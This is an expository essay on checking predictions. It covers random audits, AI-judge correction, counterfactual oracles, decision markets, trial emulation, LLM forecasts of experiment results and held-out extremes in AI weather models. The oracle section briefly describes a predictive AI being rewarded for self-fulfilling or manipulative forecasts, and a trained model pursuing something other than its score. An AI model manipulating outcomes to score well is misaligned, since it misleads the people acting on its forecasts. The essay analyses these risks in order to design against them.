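| 0 | 37% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 1 in 1,000 |
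| 2 | 18% | 2 in 1,000 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 3 in 1,000 or higher |

The audit therefore finds nothing wrong more than a third of the time. When that happens, a developer can still calculate how high the failure rate might be. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* audits is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) ≈ −*q*, so the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 audits with no failures, the limit is 3 in 1,000, so there could be as many as 300 errors among the 100,000 predictions.

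Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when they read reports of operations without a single complication. Under the same rule, a developer needs 3,000 audits without a failure to put the limit at one failure in 1,000, and three million to put it at one in a million.

The random draw matters more than the number of answers checked. Suppose someone checks 200 of a model's 8,000 answers and finds 160 correct. Unless the 200 were drawn at random, these results show only that the model's overall accuracy is between 2% and 99.5%, since the other 7,800 answers could all be wrong or all be right. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive such bounds and then simulate random audits of GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a test for which they had the correct answers.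 The model's accuracy was 80.54%, and audits of 200 answers typically came within about 2.5 percentage points of it.

Choi and colleagues grouped the answers by the model's reported confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. Models were often badly overconfident, but this did not bias the estimate, because confidence only determined each answer's group. Sampling equally from every group, including the tiny ones, raised the typical error to 4.6 points.

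### Audits and AI judges

Many developers now use a second model, an *AI judge*, instead of people to mark a model's work. The judge's verdict predicts what a human marker would say, so a developer can audit it in the same way. One shortcut is to measure the judge's error rates once on a sample with human labels, then use them to correct its verdicts everywhere else.

A judge's error rates on one AI agent may not apply to another agent that takes longer. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) cite an earlier analysis, which they did not rerun, in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of an agent's successes when its run was short, but only 18% to 48% when it was long. On a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, reusing error rates across agents misstated one agent's success rate by 0.245 on average and never ranked all four correctly in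 250 trials.

Random audits kept every agent's average error below 0.003. The method keeps the judge but corrects it. Let *m*ᵢ be the predicted human verdict on case *i*, *Y*ᵢ the actual one and *p*ᵢ the probability of auditing that case. The estimated success rate is

(1/*N*) Σ [*m*ᵢ + (*R*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)(*Y*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)].

Averaged over the random draw, the term in brackets equals *m*ᵢ + *Y*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ = *Y*ᵢ. The prediction cancels out, so its errors cannot bias the estimate, provided that each case's prediction was made without using that case's own audit. More accurate predictions make the correction smaller and the estimate more precise. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reports simulations in which a related method stayed valid even when all the judges failed together on about 8% of cases.

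A developer can also use the formula when auditing some cases more often than others, as long as every case has a known chance above zero of being audited. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends collecting more human ratings on the kinds of cases where AI ratings predict human ratings poorly.

Using a model as a judge may not save any human work. Choi and colleagues compared direct human audits with correcting a judge's verdicts for its error rates. On MMLU-Pro, the correction method needed fewer human labels than a direct audit for only 6 of 56 pairings of a model with a judge, even under idealised assumptions. On a harder test with images, it needed fewer for none. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5, but using it as the judge would have required about four times as many human labels as a direct audit. When most answers are correct,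 a judge that accepts nearly all of them will have high accuracy but be nearly useless for finding errors.

Developers can also spoil an audit by watching the results and stopping when they look decisive. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 cases each and recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every case. The interval contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of the simulations. A *confidence sequence*, a wider interval designed for continuous checking, did so in 99.5%. Its guarantee applies to a single, unchanging agent and independently drawn tasks, so developers would have to restart the audit if they updated the agent.

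### Predictions that change the outcome

Audited cases can also serve as training data. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano proposes labeling a random subset of cases after the system has made its decisions, and training on them for as long as the system is in use. If the system cannot predict which cases will be selected, the training cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that performs well on the training cases must also perform well on the others.

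This arrangement also helps when people read a prediction and change the outcome by acting on it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates this problem with 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees a forecast of a company's profit, the profit has some fixed value, say 6. If the forecast is public, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 70% of that value plus 60% of the forecast. A public forecast of 6 is therefore wrong, because it leads to a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 is right, because it leads to a profit of 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. Scoring the model on the public outcome would reward it for this *self-fulfilling prediction*. When a forecast can influence events more freely, the same score could reward manipulation.

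Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is the *counterfactual oracle*. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Before anyone sees an answer, a random draw decides between two procedures. Usually the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and people then read the answer. Occasionally there is an *erasure*, in which nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is *I*·*S*(*F*, *o*), where *F* is the true quantity, *o* is the answer, *S* is a scoring rule that favours honest forecasts, and *I* is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise.

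The oracle can earn a reward only if its answer is erased, so its best answer is the expected value of *F* given an erasure. Nobody reads an erased answer, so it cannot affect *F*. For the company in the example, the best answer is 6. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) presents the same point as a causal diagram. The outcome affects the reward only if the answer is erased, and an erased answer cannot affect the outcome.

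Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way. It learned to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast, so its error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on public ones. Anyone who uses such an oracle has to allow for the effect of reading its forecasts.

If researchers ask whether a medical treatment works, they must test the treatment when the answer is erased, or the oracle has no reason to give a useful reply. While the answer is erased, they must also not ask a second oracle the same question, because its published answer could influence the outcome that the first has to predict. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* noted that this could happen by accident if several groups ran such oracles with separate random draws. The essay itself adds that training might produce a model that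 pursues something other than its score. The design removes the reward for influencing events, but this doesn't show that a model won't try to influence them.

### Forecasts about options nobody takes

People often use forecasts to choose between options, and they can then check only the forecasts for the option they chose. In a *decision market*, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, experts forecast the result of each option, and the decision maker picks one after seeing the forecasts. Experts earn money for improving on the previous forecast for the chosen option, but forecasts for the other options are not scored.

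*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how scoring only the predictions about the chosen option rewards lying. In its example, a company will invest in either solar or wind, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The market's probabilities are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks the probability for solar is only 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, the correction about solar goes unscored, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which the expert considers the worse investment, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9.

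The earlier paper *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* offers a remedy. The decision maker gives every option some chance of selection and divides the chosen option's score by that option's chance. If an option has probability *p* and its forecast would earn *s*, the expected payment is *p* × *s*/*p* = *s*, whichever option the company favours. The same cancellation makes random audits unbiased. An honest forecast for solar earns an expected 2/9, or about 0.22, however unlikely the company is to choose solar. The lie about wind now costs an expected 2 × (2/5)² = 0.32, so the liar expects to lose about 0.10.

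Chen and colleagues also prove that no scoring rule can make honest forecasting strictly the best policy if some option has no chance of being chosen. The decision maker must therefore choose at random, and sometimes take an option that looks worse according to the forecasts. Making this rarer increases the possible payments, because the score for an option with a one-in-1,000 chance is multiplied by 1,000, and the worst-case loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. A decision maker who only needs one expert to recommend an option can avoid choosing at random, but does not get a forecast for each option.

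Scoring an AI model only on the policies people adopted on its advice would create the same incentive as the original market. Testing a random sample of policies would remedy this, but few governments would accept that for expensive or irreversible policies.

### The limits of auditing

A random audit measures average performance, which can be excellent even when a single error would be ruinous. If one prediction in 100,000 leads to disaster, a 1% audit has a 99% chance of missing it. Even if the audit selects that case, the overseer may answer only after the system has acted. Developers can audit dangerous-looking cases more heavily, but that helps only with dangers they can recognise beforehand. At Christiano's illustrative audit rate of 0.001%, it would take about 300 million decisions to collect the 3,000 audits with no failures that support a failure rate below one in 1,000.

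Scoring cases one at a time can also miss errors that matter only in combination. Suppose an overseer would object to about one instruction in every 100. Predicting "no objection" every time would be right 99% of the time, but a system that acts on those predictions would never stop for an objection. Probability forecasts would reveal more than yes-or-no predictions. Audits of whole sequences of decisions would too, but they take more work.

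The audit may also alter the process. *humans get different counterfactuals* describes how people might react when an event with a supposedly negligible probability happens. They might decide that all their models are wrong and behave wildly, or they might find the event embarrassing and undo it, for instance by turning on an AI system that was supposed to stay off. An overseer whom the system consults once a century may have forgotten the job, so Christiano proposes that one person oversee thousands of machines and review a few decisions each day or month. The overseer must also remain available and competent, which he discusses in *Synthesizing training data*. If the overseer sees the model's prediction before answering, the answer may shift towards it, which would make the audit overstate the model's accuracy.

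If the process can never be run, *p* is zero and the correction 1/*p* is undefined. Auditing an ethics committee's judgments after a day of discussion would show how well a model predicts those judgments. The model's predictions for a thousand years of error-free thought couldn't be tested this way, because no sample could include a case where that process had been run.

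## Comparing counterfactual predictions with randomised experiments

The control group in a randomised trial shows roughly how the treated group would have fared, on average, without the treatment. A researcher can predict this average outcome by a cheaper method that doesn't use the control group, then check the prediction against the control group's outcomes. Economists and medical researchers have made such comparisons for decades, mostly with statistical models. More recently, researchers have asked language models to predict the results of experiments.

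### LaLonde's test

The National Supported Work demonstration was a 1970s American programme for people with very poor job prospects, including women on welfare and men with criminal records or a history of drug addiction. It gave a random half of its participants up to a year of training, followed by help finding a job. In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde used the programme to test the methods economists relied on when they had no randomised trial.

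*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) describes LaLonde's use of a randomised trial of training. The trial indicated that training raised annual earnings by about $851 for women and $886 for men. LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with people from two national surveys, who were very different from the trainees. The men in the surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000 on average in 1975, while the men in the trial had earned about $3,000. LaLonde adjusted for such differences with the standard regression methods of the time.

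Let *Y*(1) be a person's earnings with the training and *Y*(0) the same person's earnings without it. The average effect on the trainees is

E[*Y*(1) | trained] − E[*Y*(0) | trained].

The first term is the trainees' average earnings, which are recorded. The second is a counterfactual that the researcher must predict, and any systematic error in the estimated effect comes from that prediction. If the trainees would have earned $5,000 without training and the model predicts $8,000, the estimated effect will be $3,000 too low.

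LaLonde's non-experimental estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative, as if training had made people much poorer. Their modest standard errors made them look reasonably precise. Tests of how well each model fitted the data did little to identify the ones that agreed with the trial. For a widely used subset of the men, Imbens and Xu report an effect of $1,794 from the trial, but −$8,497 and −$15,204 from simple comparisons with the two surveys.

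### What better methods fixed

In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came close to the trial's estimate for that subset by comparing the trainees only with survey members who resembled them. Imbens and Xu repeated the analysis with several modern methods. These methods need *overlap*, which means that each kind of trainee has counterparts in the comparison group. They also need *unconfoundedness*, which means that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who trained would have earned the same on average without training as those who did not train. Researchers can check overlap in the data, but they cannot check unconfoundedness directly.

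After Imbens and Xu discarded people without counterparts, the methods largely agreed. With one survey, the methods' estimates clustered around $1,911, the trial's figure for the remaining men. With the other, the trial's figure was $306 and the estimates were all negative, though too imprecise to rule out a match. In LaLonde's original, larger sample of men, most estimates were negative and did not match the trial. Agreement between methods was therefore poor evidence that they were right, much like agreement between copies of a neural network trained on the same data.

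A *placebo test* would have given some warning even without a trial. The researcher applies the same method to an outcome that the treatment could not have affected, so the correct answer is zero. Earnings in 1975 came before the training, yet every non-experimental method produced a large negative "effect" on them, even with the survey data that had yielded the right answer for later earnings. Imbens and Xu suggest that the good match on later earnings may have made researchers too confident. They contrast this case with a study of lottery players, which had six years of earlier earnings for each player and passed its placebo tests.

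Effects on particular kinds of people were harder to recover than the overall average. Imbens and Xu's estimates from the trial data ranged from −$236 to $3,817, depending on a man's characteristics. Their estimates from the first survey, before they discarded anyone, ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, although the average was close to the trial's because predictions that were too high and too low cancelled out. Discarding people without counterparts narrowed the range, but it was still much wider than the trial's.

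### Emulating drug trials from insurance records

RCT-DUPLICATE, a project led from Brigham and Women's Hospital, made the same kind of comparison for medicines. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes how the team used American insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials. For each trial, the team found patients who had started the drugs in ordinary care and roughly met its entry criteria. They matched patients on more than 100 characteristics and registered the full plan before comparing outcomes.

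In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the rate of serious heart problems was 0.87 times as high with the drug as without it. The unmatched insurance records gave a ratio of 0.57, which greatly overstated the drug's protective effect. Matching raised the ratio to 0.82, close to the trial's result.

| | All 32 trials | 16 emulated closely | 16 emulated less closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between trial and database results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
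| Same conclusion about statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate inside the trial's 95% confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |

Some trials were hard to imitate because claims data did not measure the outcome well, patients in ordinary care stop taking their drugs sooner, or nobody in ordinary care takes a placebo. A database study may then correctly answer a slightly different question from the trial. For IMPACT, a trial of a treatment for chronic lung disease, the trial ratio was 0.85 and the database ratio 1.13, so the records suggested harm where the trial had found a benefit. Wang and Schneeweiss say it is hard to separate the effects of differences in design from chance and from remaining differences between the patients.

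The figure of 0.93 is also a best case. The team had selected trials that looked feasible to imitate, and classified the emulations as close or less close only after the fact. In 30 of the 32 cases, the trial had already finished. In the other two, the team had its results before the trial's were public, so these were predictions. The database ratios were 0.91 and 1.35, and the trials later gave 0.98 and 1.28. Both are good matches, although the second trial's confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, which is wide enough to fit almost any prediction.

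### Rejecting estimates before extrapolating

These comparisons test a method on questions that a trial has already answered. Hussain, Oberst and colleagues, in *Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation* (2022), use a trial to help answer a question it did not cover. Their example is carfilzomib, a drug for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. A 2015 trial had tested a carfilzomib-based treatment in patients whose cancer had returned or resisted earlier treatment, but until 2020 no trial had tested it in newly diagnosed patients. An observational dataset covered both groups, but different analyses of it reached conflicting conclusions about the newly diagnosed patients.

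Hussain and colleagues first check every analysis against the trial, in the group that both cover. If an analysis estimates an effect *e* with standard error *s*ₑ, and the trial estimates *t* with standard error *s*ₜ, they compute

*T* = (*e* − *t*)/√(*s*ₑ² + *s*ₜ²)

and reject the analysis if *T* is too far from zero. They then take the confidence intervals that the surviving analyses give for the untested group, and report the range from the lowest limit to the highest.

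Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trial finds the drug raises survival by 10 percentage points among relapsed patients, and that every estimate has a standard error of 2 points.

| Analysis | Estimate for relapsed patients | *T* | Result | Estimate for new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | −0.35 | Keep | 6 |
| B | 12 | 0.71 | Keep | 13 |
| C | 1 | −3.18 | Reject | −3 |

For a 95% guarantee and a single trial group, the limit for *T* is ±2.24. The intervals for new patients extend 2.24 standard errors each way, so A gives 1.5 to 10.5 and B gives 8.5 to 17.5. The reported range, 1.5 to 17.5, is wide because the trial cannot distinguish A from B, but it excludes the harm that C suggested.

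The limit is 2.24 instead of the usual 1.96 because the method can fail in two ways. It may reject a valid analysis by chance, or that analysis's interval may miss the true effect. Hussain and colleagues allow a 2.5% chance of each, so with enough data the reported range misses the true effect at most 5% of the time.

This guarantee requires at least one of the analyses to be valid in both groups. The trial can refute an analysis but cannot show that it is valid for new patients, since doctors might choose their treatments for different reasons. If A and B were both biased only for new patients, both would pass and the range could be wrong. A small trial may also fail to reject a bad analysis, because large standard errors bring *T* closer to zero. The method can also reject an analysis that is right about new patients if its results do not transfer to the patients in the trial.

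A developer could try the same approach with predictions from several AI models. But each prediction would need a standard error with a known statistical meaning, and a language model's stated uncertainty doesn't automatically have one. The developer would also need a reason to think that at least one of the models was right about the untested group.

### Asking language models for the results

The first large test of language models on this task used GPT-4. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 476 treatment effects and had the model simulate the responses of a representative sample. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as good as those of human forecasters. For studies that were still unpublished, which could not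 have been in the training data, the correlation was 0.90.

Correlation does not measure whether predicted effects are the right size. If a model always predicted twice the true effect, the correlation would be 1, but its error on an effect τ would be 2τ − τ = τ, as large as the error from predicting no effect. GPT-4 overestimated effects about twofold, according to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a German newspaper report on the version of the study that *Nature* published in July 2026. Human forecasters made the same mistake. The model was also considerably less accurate on 15 large studies with field experiments. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) also notes low correlations for field experiments, and for differences in effect between demographic groups.

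Later studies of models from that period found a similar pattern. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) summarises replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Models also tended to produce significant effects where the original studies had found none. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine operations management experiments. The largest Qwen model replicated seven, and the 7-billion-parameter version only three. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, but these came from the economics literature, so the model's training data may have included some of the results.

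Some researchers therefore propose using models only to rank possible treatments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cautions that such a ranking distinguishes fewer treatments than it appears to, and that only a comparison with human data can show how many fewer in a given field.

The strongest evidence comes from newer models. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models without web access the public plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised. Vivalt then compared the models' forecasts with results first released in 2026, after each model's reported cutoff. Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome so that different outcomes could be compared.

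The test of GPT-6 Astra, the most recent model, covered 862 effects from 21 papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

Part of that error comes from noise in the experiments. If a trial's estimate is the true effect τ plus random noise with standard error SE, the expected squared error of a forecast *f* is (*f* − τ)² + SE². Even a perfect forecast would therefore have an expected squared error of SE². Vivalt subtracted this term wherever a standard error was available, which reduced Astra's mean squared error to about 0.015 and the error from predicting zero to 0.038.

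The forecasts also seem to have the right scale. A forecast that was 0.10 SD higher went with a reported effect that was about 0.086 SD higher. For a model that doubled every effect, the reported effect would be only 0.05 SD higher. The models' 80% intervals contained the result about as often as they should, and were wider for effects that were harder to predict. Success in economics evidently does not transfer to every kind of experiment. *SciPredict* (2026), a test on 405 experimental outcomes in physics, chemistry and biology, found that models were right about 20% of the time however confident they were.

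Vivalt's result is impressive, but it rests on few papers, and a handful of them account for much of the error. Leakage of results is less of a concern than in the older studies, though she could not rule it out entirely. The models recognised no results from the papers she kept, but they recognised some from papers she excluded because their findings were already public.

### From trials to questions without one

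All of these comparisons concern averages, and a trial cannot show what a treatment did to one particular person. Models also struggle with individuals on questions whose answers can be checked. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a recent study which found that *digital twins*, AI models built to imitate specific people, do not yet reproduce those people's views. Researchers can check a twin's stated views by asking the person it imitates, but they cannot check its account of how that person would have fared in a different career.

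Even for averages, a good record applies most directly to questions like those tested, and trials are not a random sample of questions. People run trials when a treatment looks promising, the trial is affordable, the risk is acceptable and the outcome will arrive within a few years. RCT-DUPLICATE further limited its selection to trials that could be imitated with insurance records. Vivalt left out about half of the effects she could otherwise have scored because the published result did not match the planned question closely enough. There is some reason to expect a model to be less accurate on the questions left out, since researchers often study treatments that already have a literature, and a model that has read that literature has more evidence to draw on.

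A research funder could reduce this problem by listing questions that a trial could answer, recording a model's predictions for all of them, and paying for trials of a few chosen at random. The results could be used to estimate the model's accuracy across the whole list, including questions nobody would otherwise have studied. The estimate would not cover questions that no trial could answer, such as how a country's economy would have grown under a different constitution.

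## Holding out a whole range of conditions

A random audit measures accuracy on the pool of cases it samples from. If people will use a model under conditions that nobody has recorded, there is no such pool. A developer can still test the model on a similar extrapolation by holding out a whole range of recorded conditions from training, then comparing the model's predictions for that range with the recorded outcomes.

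A randomly drawn test set doesn't test whether a model can extrapolate. Suppose a developer has 40 years of weather records and sets aside a random tenth of the days. Hurricanes last for days, so if one day of a hurricane is set aside, the training data will usually include other days of the same hurricane. Even if the developer sets aside whole hurricanes at random, the training data will include others just as strong.

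Extreme days are also too rare to affect the average error much. If a model's error is *e*₀ on ordinary days and *e*₁ on extreme ones, and extreme days make up a share *w* of the test set, the average error is (1 − *w*)*e*₀ + *we*₁. If *w* is 0.001 and *e*₁ is ten times *e*₀, the average is only 0.9% higher than *e*₀.

### Removing the strongest storms

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI weather model can forecast a *gray swan*, an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The model, FourCastNet, takes 20 global atmospheric variables, predicts their values six hours ahead, and repeats the process on its own output. It normally trains on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015.

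The lower the air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone, the stronger the storm. Sun and colleagues removed from the training data every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 storms and a quarter of the data. They tested the model on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5, the strongest class. For comparison, they trained the model on four other versions of the data.

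| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, but every strong storm kept | About as good as with everything |
| No strong tropical storms | Far too weak, with pressure barely below 980 hPa |
| No strong storms in the Western Pacific | For storms there, much better than with no strong storms at all |
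| No strong storms in the North Atlantic | For storms there, much better than with no strong storms at all |

The random-removal control shows that the model failed because its training data lacked strong storms, not because there was less of it. Sun and colleagues also trained five copies on each dataset from different random starting points, so the failure was not an accident of one training run.

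The failure was severe for Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a single day. Nearly all the forecasts from models trained on strong storms reached Category 5 pressures, although about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first, and none brought its pressure below 980 hPa within five days. When Sun and colleagues started these models from an already strong storm, the models forecast that it would weaken towards pressures seen in training. Nothing in these models' forecasts indicated that the forecasts were unreliable.

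The standard scores did not reveal the problem either. The models trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, storm paths and the strength of weaker storms.

The experiment also shows that deciding which conditions are new to a model takes care. The restricted training data still contained plenty of pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. These didn't help, probably because those storms draw on large-scale temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones run on the heat released when water vapour condenses. Models whose training data included strong tropical storms from another ocean did better. They forecast that every tested storm would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms they did about as well as the models trained on all the data.

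Even the models trained on everything had not learned the physics of a cyclone. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds circling a cyclone approximately satisfy

*g* ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *V*²/*r* + *fV*,

where *V* is the wind speed, *r* the distance from the centre, *Z* the height of a surface of constant pressure, *g* gravity and *f* a term for the Earth's rotation. The forecasts broke this rule within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the training data included strong storms. The models that forecast strong storms well had apparently learned to do so from comparable storms, without learning this balance.

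Sun and colleagues tested only one model on one kind of extreme weather. They conjecture that other AI weather models share the weakness because they learn in the same way. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the operational ones beat a leading conventional forecasting system by a wider margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. But this measured forecasting skill on recent storms. Testing whether the newer models can extrapolate would require retraining them without strong storms or waiting for a storm that exceeds the record.

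### Predicting a subsidy from families who never received one

PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997, paid poor rural families if their children attended school on at least 85% of days. The average payment was about $55 a month, around a quarter of family income. The government introduced it as a randomised experiment in 506 villages, of which 320 received the programme and 186 served as controls.

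Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, used the experiment to test an economic model in which a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each child up to the age of 15 will go to school, work or stay at home. They fitted the model only to families who had received no subsidy, in the control villages and in the other villages before payments began, so the held-out regime was life with the subsidy. The published version, Wolpin and Todd's *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), uses the same method.

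Data on parents who had never received a school subsidy could be used to predict how they would respond to one, because sending a child to school already meant giving up the child's wage, and children's wages varied. Suppose a family has an income of *y* without the child's earnings, the child could earn *w*, and the subsidy is *s*. With the subsidy, the family can spend *y* + *s* if the child goes to school and *y* + *w* if the child works. A family without the subsidy, but with an income of *y* + *s* and a child who could earn only *w* − *s*, can also spend *y* + *s* if the child goes to school and *y* + *s* + (*w* − *s*) = *y* + *w* if the child works. The two families face the same choice, so what the second family does can be used to predict what the first would do.

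This simplified argument assumes that parents treat a peso from the government like a peso their child earns. It fails if the subsidy exceeds the wage, because no child has a negative wage. The prediction then depends on the equations the economists chose.

For children aged 12 to 15, the model predicted attendance under the programme to within a percentage point of the observed rates, which were about 75% for girls and 77% for boys. Matching attendance is easier than matching the programme's effect on it, since most of these children would have gone to school anyway. For girls, the model predicted an effect of 10.1 points in one version of the calculation, and the experimental estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3 points, depending on the method. The model predicted a similar-sized effect for boys, but the experiment found a smaller one that was mostly indistinguishable from zero. The model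 did worst on children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. It overestimated their attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys, although there were too few of these children to measure the programme's effect precisely.

Todd and Wolpin argue that such a test is more convincing than a good fit to the original data, because economists usually revise a model until it fits. Their own model fit imperfectly in places. For example, it overestimated working girls' wages by 28%, but still predicted the subsidy's effect on girls well.

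Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2009), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, used the same experiment but included villages with the programme when fitting their model. This let them estimate whether subsidies and children's earnings affect decisions differently, whereas Todd and Wolpin had to assume that the two have the same effect. But because they used the experiment to fit the model, it can no longer serve as an independent test.

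Todd and Wolpin also predicted outcomes that the experiment could not check. If the programme had existed throughout each couple's marriage, the model implies that their children would have completed about 0.54 more years of school. The successful test supports this prediction less strongly than it supports one for the following year. When Todd and Wolpin simulated families from the date of marriage without a subsidy, predicted attendance at ages 12 to 15 was 6 to 10 points too low, compared with at most 5 points for predictions one year ahead.

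### Waiting for the climate to change

Climate modellers in the 1970s predicted how the Earth would respond to concentrations of carbon dioxide that no instrument had yet recorded. The world later reached those concentrations, so the predictions could be tested under new conditions without withholding any data. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections, published between 1970 and 2001, with temperatures up to 2017 or the end of the projection. Modellers could not have adjusted their models to fit temperatures that had not yet occurred, whereas they may have adjusted a model that is tested on past decades to fit those decades.

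A projection can fail because the physics is wrong, or because the modeller assumed the wrong emissions. Hausfather and colleagues separated the two using *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other factors, in watts per square metre. For each projection and for the real climate, they calculated

implied warming = 3.7 × Δ*T*/Δ*F*,

where Δ*T* is the change in temperature, Δ*F* is the change in forcing from human activity and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A model with the right physics should give about the right value even if people emitted far more or less than its author expected.

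Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed temperatures, and 14 were consistent with the observed warming per unit of forcing. James Hansen's 1988 projections are the best-known case. His middle scenario, which he considered the most plausible, overestimated subsequent warming by about 54%. But forcing in that scenario also grew about 27% faster than it did in reality. Correcting for this leaves an error of about 21% (1.54/1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the uncertainty of the comparison.

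Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change.

| Projection | Skill on temperature | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen, 1988, high emissions | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, low emissions | 0.66 | 0.28 |
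| Manabe and Stouffer, 1993 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

Mitchell's projection, like several models of the time, assumed that the atmosphere adjusts at once. This left out the heat that the deep ocean absorbs, so the model predicted too much warming for a given forcing. It also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made its forcing too low. The two errors largely cancelled, so its temperature forecast was very accurate. The forecast would have been worse if other gases had stopped increasing, because only the first error would have remained.

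In Hansen's low-emissions scenario, forcing stopped rising after 2000, and because the oceans respond slowly, warming was no longer proportional to forcing. The scenario's low second score may therefore reflect a limit of the method more than a problem with the physics. Many of the scores also have wide margins of error.

Correcting a failed forecast for its wrong assumptions can easily become an excuse. The correction is more credible in Hausfather and colleagues' study because they only included projections published with their assumed carbon dioxide levels, so nobody could invent the assumptions afterwards. Anyone predicting the effect of a policy in 2040 could likewise record the conditions the prediction depends on when they make it.

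RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concluded that the results should increase confidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". That seems fair for global average temperature, where models of very different complexity rely on the same well-understood energy balance. The comparison did not cover rainfall or regional climates, and a model could be much worse at predicting those.

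### Accurate orbits without the law of gravitation

A more direct test for the mechanism is whether a model can use it for a different task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used ten million simulated solar systems to train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict planets' next positions from their earlier ones. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

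Vafa and colleagues compare this with the work of the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who described planetary orbits very accurately as ellipses but could not explain them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law that also applied to other problems. Under that law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them.

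To test whether the network had made the same step, they trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, starting with 1% of the true forces in our own solar system. A network that had learned gravitation should need only a few examples, but this network's predictions were poor. They then repeated this on 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best matched the network's predictions. Across five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, one of which was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when they applied it to a predictor given the masses, positions and velocities directly.

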